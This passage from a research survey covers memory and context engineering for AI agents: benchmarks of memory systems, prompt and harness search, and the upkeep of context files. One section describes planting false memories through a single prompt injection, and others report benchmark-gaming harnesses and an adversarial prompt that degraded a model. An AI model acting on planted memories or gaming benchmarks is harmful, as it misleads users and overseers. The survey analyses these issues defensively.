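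ReasoningBank scored 12% on MemoryArena, among the weakest results. One of its authors also worked on MemoryArena, so the test probably wasn't biased against it. The general lessons it stores are a poor substitute for exact details, such as which camera the agent bought. The averages should be treated with some caution, because most of them get more than half their value from a set of only 20 physics problems.

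Memory did help with web research, where the history of a task averaged more than 120,000 tokens. The agent succeeded 6% of the time with the full history and 24% with Mem0. But keyword search did slightly better, at 28%, so the benefit probably came from giving the model less text rather than from reorganising it.

Coding agents gain a little more from memory, at least on difficult tasks. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through real past tasks from a repository in chronological order. Five memory systems saved notes from this work, and the agent then attempted a later task from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers blocked sites where it could find the published fixes. Without memory, the agent solved 73% of the tasks with those sites blocked and 93% with them accessible.

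The study focused on 133 tasks that the agent usually failed. In fresh runs without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them. After working on 13 to 35 earlier tasks, it solved 35.3% to 42.6% with the memory systems. It solved 39.6% when the harness put the full records of the earlier tasks into its context.

With the full records, the agent took 113 steps per task instead of 185, but used about 33 million input tokens per task. The memory systems barely changed the number of steps and used about 6 million tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the full records saved steps because they preserved the order of searches, failed attempts and test results, which the shorter notes often left out.

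Memory could do little to improve results on tasks the agent could already do, and it could make them worse. The agent solved 94.0% of a sample of 50 such tasks without memory. When the history mixed related and unrelated work, the memory systems averaged 93.5% on these tasks and 38.8% on the difficult ones. If the sample is representative, these results amount to a gain of only about 1 point across the whole benchmark.

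*VibeMemBench* helps explain why the gain is so small. In each of its 111 tasks, a short note from an earlier task had improved a reference model's results. When five other models received the same notes, their success rates rose by 0 to 4.5 points, and none of these gains was clearly distinguishable from chance. All five models took fewer steps.

The researchers then had four memory systems write and select notes from the same history. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and system, the agent did no better than without memory. The systems usually found relevant history, but many of their notes buried the fix in a long transcript or reduced it to a generic sentence. The researchers also deleted lines from some of the transcripts that had lowered success. Deleting random lines helped about as much as deleting lines that looked like instructions, which suggests that length was a large part of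 the problem. Some of that improvement is probably chance, because the researchers chose cases that had gone badly the first time.

The same problem also affects their conclusion that a note tends to help a weaker model and harm a stronger one. A model that happened to succeed in all four runs without memory can only do the same or worse with a note. A second set of runs without memory would show how much of the pattern is chance.

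### How stored mistakes spread

Xiong and colleagues studied three agents that store past tasks with their answers and use the ones most similar to a new task as examples. One answers questions about patient records by writing code, another plans a path for a self-driving car, and the third classifies attacks on a network. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer usually resembled the stored answer, a pattern the researchers call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer is right and suits the new task, but it also leads agents to repeat stored mistakes.

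A small calculation shows how copying can leave an agent worse off than if it had no memory. Suppose the agent gets 20% of tasks wrong on its own. With memory, it adapts a stored answer 80% of the time. Adapting a wrong answer always fails, and adapting a right one fails 5% of the time. If the harness stores every answer, the error rate p settles where

p = 0.8 × [p + 0.05(1 − p)] + 0.2 × 0.2

which gives p ≈ 33%. If the harness stores only correct answers, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 8%. The numbers are invented, but the experiments followed a similar pattern. The table shows each agent's success under four rules for adding to memory.

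| What the harness adds | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the starting examples remain | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that match the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

To test whether errors in the stored answers were responsible, the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored answers with correct ones and left the examples otherwise unchanged. The agent's performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every answer, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks.

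Deleting records also helped, provided the harness could judge results accurately. The researchers removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. When the harness judged results against known solutions, this raised success to 42.7%, 51.8% and 67.7% on the three tasks. Some of the deleted records were probably correct but misleading, because a similar-looking task needed a different answer. Also deleting rarely used records cut the patient-records memory from 1,012 entries to 248 without lowering accuracy. But when a model judged the results, deleting records that had led to poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

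A real harness rarely has the known solution to check against, although a coding agent's tests can be a close substitute. The main experiments also used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same copying.

ReasoningBank seems less affected by inaccurate judgements. Its judge correctly identified whether a run had succeeded only 72.7% of the time, but raising that to 90% in simulations made little difference. One possible reason is that a lesson such as "check every page of results" is useful even if it came from a failed run, whereas an agent that copies a wrong answer repeats the error.

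However, general lessons don't prevent misuse. Chen and colleagues read runs in which their coding agent used memory and failed tasks it had always solved without it. In 115 of these runs, a note had visibly shaped the mistake. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage, sometimes after finding the right file. In other cases, it kept following a note that its own tests had contradicted.

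### Outdated and conflicting notes

A note can also go out of date before the agent uses it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user states a fact in one session, such as an agreed refund, and changes it in another. In a later session, the agent needs the latest value to choose the right action and can get it only from the earlier sessions. Agents without memory never succeeded. The table shows the range of results for GPT-4.1 mini across the three kinds of work.

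| Form of memory | Success with an updated fact |
|---|---|
| Full record of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Store of facts, with new values overwriting old ones | 75–100% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% |
| Embedding search over past sessions | 35–70% |
| Fact store combined with embedding search | 50–80% |

Embedding search did badly because an old refund and a new one are equally similar to a question about refunds, so the agent may receive both. The full record keeps both refunds in order, while a fact store or a summary keeps only the latest. Adding embedding search to the fact store made results worse because it brought back old values.

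In 55 of the embedding-search cases, the correct value was in the agent's context, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra say the agent ignored a correct memory in the other 25. But if the old value was usually in the context too, an agent picking between the two at random would have done about as well. Their automatic check also missed some cases where the agent used the correct value in a different format.

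The pattern held for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and in a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5. Full records were reliable, but in the simplest customer-support jobs they cost about twice as much per session as the fact store. These histories were short, so the difference would grow with more sessions.

Overwriting works less well for lessons. In one experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents scored 43.2% when a model kept rewriting the stored lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 76.6% with unedited records of past runs. Models grouped unrelated cases together and drew overly general lessons, and each rewrite built on the errors of the last. Overwriting can still suit a fact like a refund, which has one current value, but a lesson depends on details that a rewrite can lose.

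A note can become outdated even when no later note directly contradicts it. A user who moves to another city has probably changed gyms, even if nobody says so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which later evidence makes a memory out of date. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation, and they had trouble recognising that one change should invalidate related memories. Dating each note would help with direct conflicts but not with indirect ones.

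### Personal details that have nothing to do with the request

Assistants often remember a user's job, age or tastes. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems return such details even when they are irrelevant, because they return the closest matches instead of nothing. Models then gave these details too much weight and flattered users more. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant preferences also interfered with models' understanding of the request. Having the model reason about whether a preference matters before using it fixed 80% of a set of bad responses from a large commercial assistant.

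The effect can be hard to see in the final answer. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models open-ended questions with and without stored details about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. They sorted each step of the models' stated reasoning by the value it appealed to. The details shifted the reasoning by a medium to large amount, well beyond the effect of adding irrelevant text, even when the answers remained plausible. A shift isn't always harmful, since good advice can depend on someone's age. But a user who reads only the answer can't tell which remembered detail influenced it.

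### Planted memories

To plant a false note in an agent's memory, an attacker needs prompt injection to work only once, when the agent is deciding what to save. In later sessions, the harness may present the note as the agent's own knowledge.

Mishra and Mishra measured the effect of false records, although not of a deliberate attack. They inserted outdated values into the customer-support agent's memory. Corrupting 30% of records this way reduced success by 25 points with the fact store and embedding search combined, and by 20 points with the fact store alone. Only the 25-point drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Contradictory or irrelevant records had small effects that could have been due to chance.

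An earlier version of the fact store accepted only facts that matched hand-written patterns, and it lost at most 5 points. The later version used a model instead of the patterns, and the model saved corrupted records that the patterns would have rejected. A strict format is therefore one possible defence, but someone has to write the patterns for each kind of work, and an attacker could imitate them. An attacker could also word a note so that the search would select it, so random corruption is a poor guide to the damage a deliberate attack could do.

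Other defences follow from the steps of the memory cycle, though these experiments didn't test them. The harness can block text from untrusted web pages from being saved and record the source of every note. Before a risky action, it can check a remembered value against the original source. Like other defences against prompt injection, these checks are stronger in ordinary code than in an instruction to the model.

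### Memory compared with a program's stored state

Ordinary programs are also affected by what they saved earlier. If a shop's database contains the wrong address, the shop will send the parcel there. But the address affects the program only where the code reads it, and a programmer can search for every such place. The database can also keep only one current address per customer and reject any address without a postcode.

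While a remembered sentence such as "the customer has moved and was annoyed about the delay" is in the context, it can affect any decision the model makes, including the address on the parcel, the size of a refund or the tone of a message about something else. It may also fail to affect the one decision it was meant for. The fact store works like a database until the harness inserts a fact into the context. After that, the model treats the fact as text.

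A team can reduce this uncertainty by keeping values that must be exact in ordinary program state. For instance, a refund tool could read the agreed amount from the database, so the model only has to decide whether to call the tool. Memory is better suited to information that doesn't fit in a database field, such as why an earlier fix failed.

Moving notes from a file to a database is refactoring by the identical-tokens test if the harness still inserts the same text in the same place. Changing how the harness ranks the notes may change the agent's behaviour, even if nobody edits them.

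## Can context be improved automatically?

A team can improve a prompt by editing it, rerunning the agent on some tasks and keeping the edit if the agent completes more of them. A program can automate this process without changing the model's weights, by searching for the text, or the code that assembles it, that scores highest on a set of sample tasks.

Let H stand for everything around the model that the search may change, x for a task, τ for the record of one run and r for the score that the run earns. The search looks for

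H* = arg max E[r(τ, x)]

where the maximum is over all permitted versions of H, and E averages over every task the agent will face and over chance differences between runs. Nobody can compute that average, because it includes tasks that haven't arrived yet. A careful search therefore divides its sample tasks into three groups. The optimiser reads its runs on the search tasks in full. Validation tasks help it choose between candidates. Test tasks stay out of the search altogether, and the score on them estimates how the result will do on new work.

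These methods use scoring, whereas the agents described earlier wrote their AGENTS.md files and skills once and then used them without checking whether they helped.

### Rewriting a prompt after reading its failures

GEPA, a method that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, works like this:

1. Start a pool that contains only the original prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the system on a few search tasks.
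3. Show a model the prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and any text the scorer produced, such as a compiler error. The model works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
4. Run the new version on the same few tasks. If its average score is higher, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until the budget of runs is used up, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

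In step 2, GEPA picks from the prompts that do best on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many. A prompt with a mediocre average may still contain the instruction needed to solve a particular kind of task. On four benchmarks, this method raised a small Qwen model's average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

One system answered questions by searching a document collection twice. Its original instruction for the second search was one sentence that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version was about a page long and instructed the model to search for what the first search had missed. It included an example: if the first result has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, search for the region. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the system's score on the HotpotQA benchmark rose from 38%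 to 69%.

### Prompt search compared with training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. Both started from the same Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Original | GRPO, 24,000 runs | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
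| HoVer (several searches) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average and used far fewer runs. One likely reason is that GRPO learns only from each run's score, whereas GEPA's reflecting model can read why the run failed.

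Most of the lead comes from the two search benchmarks, where a written explanation of the procedure could help a lot. Training did better on the AIME exam, where the model mainly has to reason better, although a 6-point lead on 30 problems is only about two problems. Training was also short. Agrawal and colleagues note that other work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs, so the result shows that prompt search is efficient when runs are limited, but not that it can outperform longer training.

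A team can also adapt the harness and train the model together, as in the system *HarnessForge* (2026) describes. The paper reports that leaving out the harness changes lowered final scores on two benchmarks by 6.15% and 5.00%, while leaving out the training lowered them by 2.56% and 3.00%. Shao and colleagues trained a model to edit its own context and also used a GEPA-style loop to write it a skill for doing so. The skill raised accuracy by up to 35.9 points on held-out examples of a synthetic task, with no change to the weights.

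Prompt search can also find prompts that lower a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues used it to look for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME problems without contradicting the task. The most effective prompt mixed facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the formatting instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in.

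### Small edits instead of full rewrites

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that repeated rewriting tends to shorten a prompt until it loses useful detail. Its example comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. The agent used Dynamic Cheatsheet, the self-updating document of methods discussed in the previous section, which a model rewrote in full after each task. After 60 steps, the document held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without a document.

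Their own method, ACE, keeps a list of short notes, called a playbook, and updates it in small pieces instead of having a model rewrite the whole list. Each note has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled. One model attempts a task with the playbook and marks the notes it used. A second reads the attempt and extracts lessons, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or amended notes. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates.

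DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% on AppWorld without a playbook, 46.4% with a prompt from GEPA and 59.4% with ACE. A simpler version of ACE, which lacked the separate lesson-writing model and went through the search tasks only once, reached 55.1%. GPT-5.1, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 54.2% to 60.2% on the easier half of the benchmark.

Building the playbook took 39 million input tokens, against 204 million for GEPA. Running the agent with the playbook costs more, because it read about 366,000 input tokens per task instead of 172,000. Zhang and colleagues found that caching cut the cost of ACE's input by 82.6%. But caching would also make the ordinary agent cheaper, so the longer context may still cost more.

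It is less clear that a long playbook is generally better than a short prompt. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) reran ACE and GEPA on five tasks in finance, chemistry, medicine, law and content safety. ACE did better than GEPA on three tasks and worse on two. On the medical task, pasting in as many training examples as would fit worked better than either method.

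Ye and colleagues propose letting the search choose the form of the context as well as its content. One agent writes a procedure for learning from the sample tasks. A second follows the procedure, reads a large batch of runs and produces files and retrieval code in any format. The first agent then uses the validation score to revise the procedure. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. On the finance task, a 1,500-token context scored 73%, while ACE's 79,000-token playbook scored 70%. The search also took 1.9 hours, compared with 25.8 for ACE.

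The method scored highest on all five tasks, with an average relative improvement of 89.1% over the base model, compared with 70.7% for ACE. More than half of that 89.1% comes from the chemistry task, where accuracy rose from 6% to 20%. Revising the procedure seems to matter less than the freedom to write files. On the finance task, the second agent scored 73% with no procedure, 71% with a fixed one and 75% with one that the first agent kept revising.

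### Searching over the harness's code

The next step is to search over the program that builds the context, called the harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) does this with a coding agent. Each harness already tried has a folder containing its source code, scores and complete run records. In each round, the agent searches these folders for the causes of earlier failures and writes new harnesses. An outer program checks that the new harnesses work, scores them on the search tasks and saves the results. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

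The full records were essential. On a text-classification problem, the best harness scored 56.7% on the search tasks when the agent could read the full records. When the agent had only code and scores, the best harness scored 41.3%, and adding summaries of the runs didn't help (38.7%).

The winning classifier is a program that helps by arranging text. It lists every possible label, adds the most relevant past example of each, and puts similar examples with different labels side by side. It scored 48.6% on held-out tests in chemistry, medicine and law, while ACE scored 40.9% with more than four times as many context tokens. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% and ACE averaged 70.2%.

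The same comparison gives reason for caution about rankings in this field. Ye and colleagues' method scored 40.0%, slightly below ACE, while pasting in all the labelled examples scored 40.8%. The order may have changed because Lee and colleagues used a different base model. Bias against ACE is an unlikely explanation, since ACE's lead author also worked on Meta-Harness.

### What the code has to change

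Meta-Harness improves agents by editing code, but this is consistent with the earlier contrast between prompts and code organisation, because an edit to the harness can help only if it changes what the model receives, what its tool calls do or when the loop stops.

*HarnessCompass* (2026) draws a related distinction between guidance, such as prompts, tool descriptions, skills and memory, and structure, such as tool implementations and the code that controls the loop. A clean ablation would change one group at a time. The closest equivalent in Lee and colleagues' paper is the log of a search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks for agents.

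The starting harness scored 64.4% in that search. The first two candidates combined repairs to the control flow with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposing agent suspected the prompt, so it tested one set of repairs without it, and the score rose to 63.3%. Further changes to the loop also failed. The seventh candidate, the best up to that point, left the loop alone and added about 80 lines of code that run one command before the first model call. The command lists the installed languages, the package managers and the contents of the working folder, and the harness puts this list into the first prompt.

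In this search, the prompt edit hurt performance most, added information improved it most, and repairs to the control flow helped little. The evidence comes from one log, and gaps of 5 or 6 points on so few tasks could partly be chance. But the successful edit fits the pattern in the studies of context files and skills, because it gave the agent facts it needed and would otherwise have taken several turns to find.

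### How much of a gain is real?

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to score it. The final version solved 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built harness it started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks. They defend the overlap as standard practice on a benchmark too small to split. They also checked the code for strings copied from particular tasks, but a harness can still benefit from patterns shared across the benchmark.

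Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how often this happens. They ran Meta-Harness and two similar systems in 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark, and divided each gain on the search tasks into three parts:

gain = O + T + G

O is overfitting, measured as the drop in score when benchmark-specific shortcuts are disabled. T is the improvement the original harness gets from using as much computation as the new one, for instance by answering ten times and taking a vote. G is the rest of the gain. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, O averaged 54% of it, T 14% and G about 32%.

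Some shortcuts were blatant. ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent must find and move objects. For a very small Qwen model, the search produced a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually kept. The program solved every search task without calling the model. On a set of maths questions, different systems separately found that one answer option was correct unusually often.

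On SWE-bench Verified, almost all of the gain fell into G, but G is only an upper bound on real improvement. In two of the five SWE-bench combinations with a significant gain, the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

Luck could explain part of this. Suppose a search tries 20 harnesses that are all equally good, each with a 60% chance of solving any given task, and scores each one once on 50 tasks. The standard error of a score is about 7 points, and the best of 20 such scores will on average be about 13 points too high. The best harness would appear to solve about 73% of tasks, even though it is no better than the others. Choosing by validation score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the highest validation score is also likely to be partly luck. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a search in which the prompt with the best validation score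 reached 49.3% on the test, while a prompt that had never been through validation got four more questions right and reached 52.0%.

Newer work makes it harder for a harness to pass the final test by accident. *VERSE* (2026) develops its harnesses on Python repositories and also tests them on later tasks, most of which are in other programming languages. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes five benchmarks in every round, so a trick specific to one of them is less likely to be kept.

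### Unreliable feedback

All these searches need a reliable score. ACE did nearly as well on AppWorld without the correct answers (57.2%) as with them, because an agent that runs code can see whether the code worked. Labelling terms in financial documents gives no such signal. When ACE learned that task as it went along, without correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

Occasional bad feedback did much less harm. Zhang and colleagues had a model write deliberately harmful lessons at regular intervals. When it did so at every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% when it wrote no harmful lessons. Accuracy fell below the base model's only when every lesson was harmful.

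### Moving the result to another model

A prompt, unlike trained weights, is easy to copy to a new model. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that GEPA had written for the small Qwen model, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. A retrieval program that Meta-Harness had developed with one model also improved olympiad maths scores on four others. The average gain across all five models was 4.7 points over no retrieval, but only 1.3 over ordinary keyword search.

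Contexts transferred less reliably from a strong model to weaker ones. Ye and colleagues gave three smaller models contexts made with DeepSeek-V3.1. For Llama 3.3, ACE's legal playbook lowered the score from 0.24 to 0.19 out of 1, while Ye and colleagues' more compact context raised it to 0.27. They suggest that smaller models struggle with long contexts, and that ACE's notes may be too closely tied to the mistakes of the model that produced them. Transfer therefore seems to work best when the text explains the task. Advice about one model's weaknesses may be useless to another, as Anthropic found when it removed most of Claude Code's old instructions.

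### Spending the money on more attempts

A search uses many runs, which a team could instead use to attempt the tasks directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two uses on a corrected version of the TerminalBench tasks, with five rounds for each method. The figures are average pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

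| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, keep the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt, revised repeatedly | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| One harness, improved across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| A separate harness, improved for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

In the first column, the agent had to judge its own work. Trying to improve a shared harness on that basis lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate from 75.3% to 69.7%. In the second column, the best of the five attempts was selected using the benchmark's own tests, an advantage few users have. Selecting among the runs from the shared-harness search in the same way raised that method's score to 79.0%, still below the score for five plain attempts.

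The comparison is somewhat unfair to harness search, because five rounds are few and a team runs a search only once but must make the extra attempts on every future task. Scoring 60 harnesses on 89 tasks takes 5,340 runs. Making five attempts instead of one adds four runs per task, so the search would require fewer runs overall after about 1,335 tasks, not counting the agent that proposes the harnesses. This advantage depends on the search's gain carrying over to those tasks, and Wang and colleagues found limited generalisation when they tested on tasks outside the search.

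Search did better in long, unfamiliar games that give detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the harness to each game scored 80% higher, in relative terms, than using the same budget for revised attempts.

Automatic improvement also depends on the model having a problem that better text can fix. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a ten-round search for a better DeepSeek-V4-Flash harness on the same terminal tasks. The model solved 70.8% with the original harness, the best candidate matched that figure, and the other nine did worse. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no significant gain from prompt search on leading reasoning models, and six ways of optimising the prompt tied on 190 very hard exam questions. A better prompt can correct a model that misunderstands the procedure, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the team has to supply it through retrieval or use a stronger model.

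## How are prompts and memory files tested and maintained?

Many repositories are public, so researchers can read their context files and the full history of edits to them.

### What context files contain

Context files have spread quickly. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 466 of 10,000 well-established repositories (4.7%). *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. The samples differ, but not enough to explain a fivefold gap.

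Most of these files explain how to work on the code. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 332 files by hand. Test procedures appeared in 75.9%, coding details such as style in 70.8% and the system's architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8% mentioned security and 14.5% performance. An agent may have no other way to learn a project's own security rules, such as which data it must never log, though a general reminder to write secure code would probably add little.

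Zarzycki used Claude models to sort 341,852 statements from these files and found that 74.0% of the instructions had no stated reason. Only 10.8% of repositories with a file included evidence, such as a past incident, for any instruction. The models' labels are approximate. They matched Zarzycki's own choice of topic less than half the time in most comparisons, though they were better at telling rules from descriptions.

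### How the files grow and go out of date

Half of the 155 AGENTS.md files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined had never changed. By October 2026, 80.0% of the AGENTS.md files in Zarzycki's census had more than one commit (a saved set of changes), partly because they had existed for longer. Private companies may be less diligent about maintaining their files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a finding that teams in 441 company repositories had never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files.

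Edits to context files mostly add instructions. Of the 100 edits Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and 19 removed some.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two-thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in mass rewrites, which removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. After a mass rewrite, files grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before it.

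The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added an instruction, and adding one is easier than deleting one safely, which requires knowing what it prevents. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Old instructions might also survive because they are useful. A statistical model in which weak instructions are deleted early fitted the data worse, but a file's history can't show which instructions were worth keeping.

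Instructions also go out of date when the code changes. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) calls this "context rot", a term also used for the loss of accuracy in long contexts. Treude and Baltes ran an existing README checker on the context files of 356 repositories to find names of functions, files and libraries that were in the code when the context file was first committed but have since disappeared. The checker flagged at least one in 23.0% of repositories. One author checked 50 of the flagged names and found that 32 were actually outdated. Because the checker raises false alarms and also misses names added to the context file later, the true share of repositories could be lower or higher.

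An outdated line in a context file can do damage because agents tend to follow it. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, which broke the project's own tests in 17 cases.

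Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the tests passed in every run. But the documentation was outdated in all 40 projects. If a team is halfway through adopting a new convention, the documentation may be right and most of the code out of date, in which case the same sentence would mislead the agent.

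### Which software practices carry over

Version control works for prompts much as it does for code. A team can see who changed a line and when, undo the change, and update an instruction in the same commit as the code it describes. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, for example, found a commit in the database project RDF4J that fixed an unreliable test and added instructions for agents on how to handle such tests.

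Prompts can also be reviewed and assigned owners, as code is, though a reviewer can judge only whether an instruction is clear and correct, not how the model will respond to it. A named owner is useful mainly for remembering why a line is there, and a written reason can do the same after the owner leaves. Chakrabarti tested written reasons by having a model maintain a prompt over 51 rounds, adding instructions when an agent failed hidden requirements and deleting those it classed as unnecessary. Without written reasons, the prompt ended up 211.3% larger than the reference set of instructions. When the maintaining model could attach reasons as comments, which the agent never received, the prompt ended up only 1.4% larger. The comments kept the prompt short, but both versions met just 44.0% of the requirements, compared with about 85% for the reference instructions.

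These controls are harder to apply to an agent's memory. Anthropic used to encourage users to save notes to CLAUDE.md themselves, but Claude now saves memories automatically. Automatic memories can change an agent's behaviour without anyone reviewing them, unless the team also keeps the memory files under version control.

A compiler rejects many kinds of inconsistent code, but nothing comparable rejects a prompt that contradicts itself. One project's context file tells the agent to put new components in packages/ui/components and later to create them in packages/components. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for such conflicts in 100 popular repositories. The model flagged 28 files, and a person confirmed 16 of them. Commercial prompts have the same problem. *Arbiter* (2026) reports four direct contradictions in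 one version of Claude Code's system prompt. The prompt told the model always to use its to-do list tool, but the instructions for committing code told it never to use that tool. A person would probably read the second instruction as an exception to the first.

A successful test of one instruction also doesn't show that the others still work. The sentence Xu and Wu added was in a different file from the project's instructions, yet it changed how the agents treated nearly all of the conventions tested.

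Deletion has a similar problem. Suppose two lines both tell the agent to run the tests before finishing. Removing either one changes nothing, so a team that tries each deletion separately may conclude that it needs neither line. Chakrabarti points out that ruling out every such combination means testing every subset of the instructions. For a median file of 39 instructions, that is 2³⁹, or about 550 billion versions. A team can reduce this problem by deleting one line at a time and testing each deletion on the already shortened file. One pass through the file takes at most 39 tests, but each test can miss a small loss, and these losses add up over many deletions.

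### Testing a change step by step

Suppose a team wants to save time by telling its agent to run only the tests for files it has changed.

1. Fix the model version, reasoning effort, harness version, tool list and memory files, so that the new instruction is the only difference.
2. Choose tasks that resemble the agent's real work, including some that depend on other instructions in the file. Decide in advance what counts as success.
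3. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks, each from a fresh copy of the repository. Alternate between them, so that any change on the provider's side affects both.
4. Repeat each task, because identical runs can differ.
5. For each task, compare the two versions' success rates and costs, then average the differences.

In step 2, a team has to decide how much variation it will accept. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda, lists how to define a regression in a non-deterministic system as an open problem. For this edit, the team might accept the new version if it costs less and lowers the pass rate by no more than 3 percentage points.

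Detecting a difference that small takes a lot of tasks. If each version runs once on its own separate set of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first factor is then about 7.85. Near a 50% pass rate, the terms in square brackets add up to about 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference therefore takes about 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 392 tasks per version, and a 3-point difference about 4,360.

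Running both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, because some tasks are harder than others and pairing removes that source of variation. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing results task by task for this reason. If the versions get different results on a share d of the tasks, and their pass rates differ by δ, the number of tasks is

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

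The table assumes that the results differ on 20% of tasks. A 10-point gain would then mean that 15% of tasks go from fail to pass and 5% from pass to fail.

| Design | To detect 10 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each version | 392 tasks per version | 4,360 tasks per version |
| Same tasks for both versions | 149 tasks | 1,736 tasks |

The figure of 149 is consistent with Khatri's estimate for context files. Pairing helps less when results depend mostly on chance. If the versions got different results on half of the tasks, as they would if each result were a coin toss, the team would need almost as many tasks per version as before.

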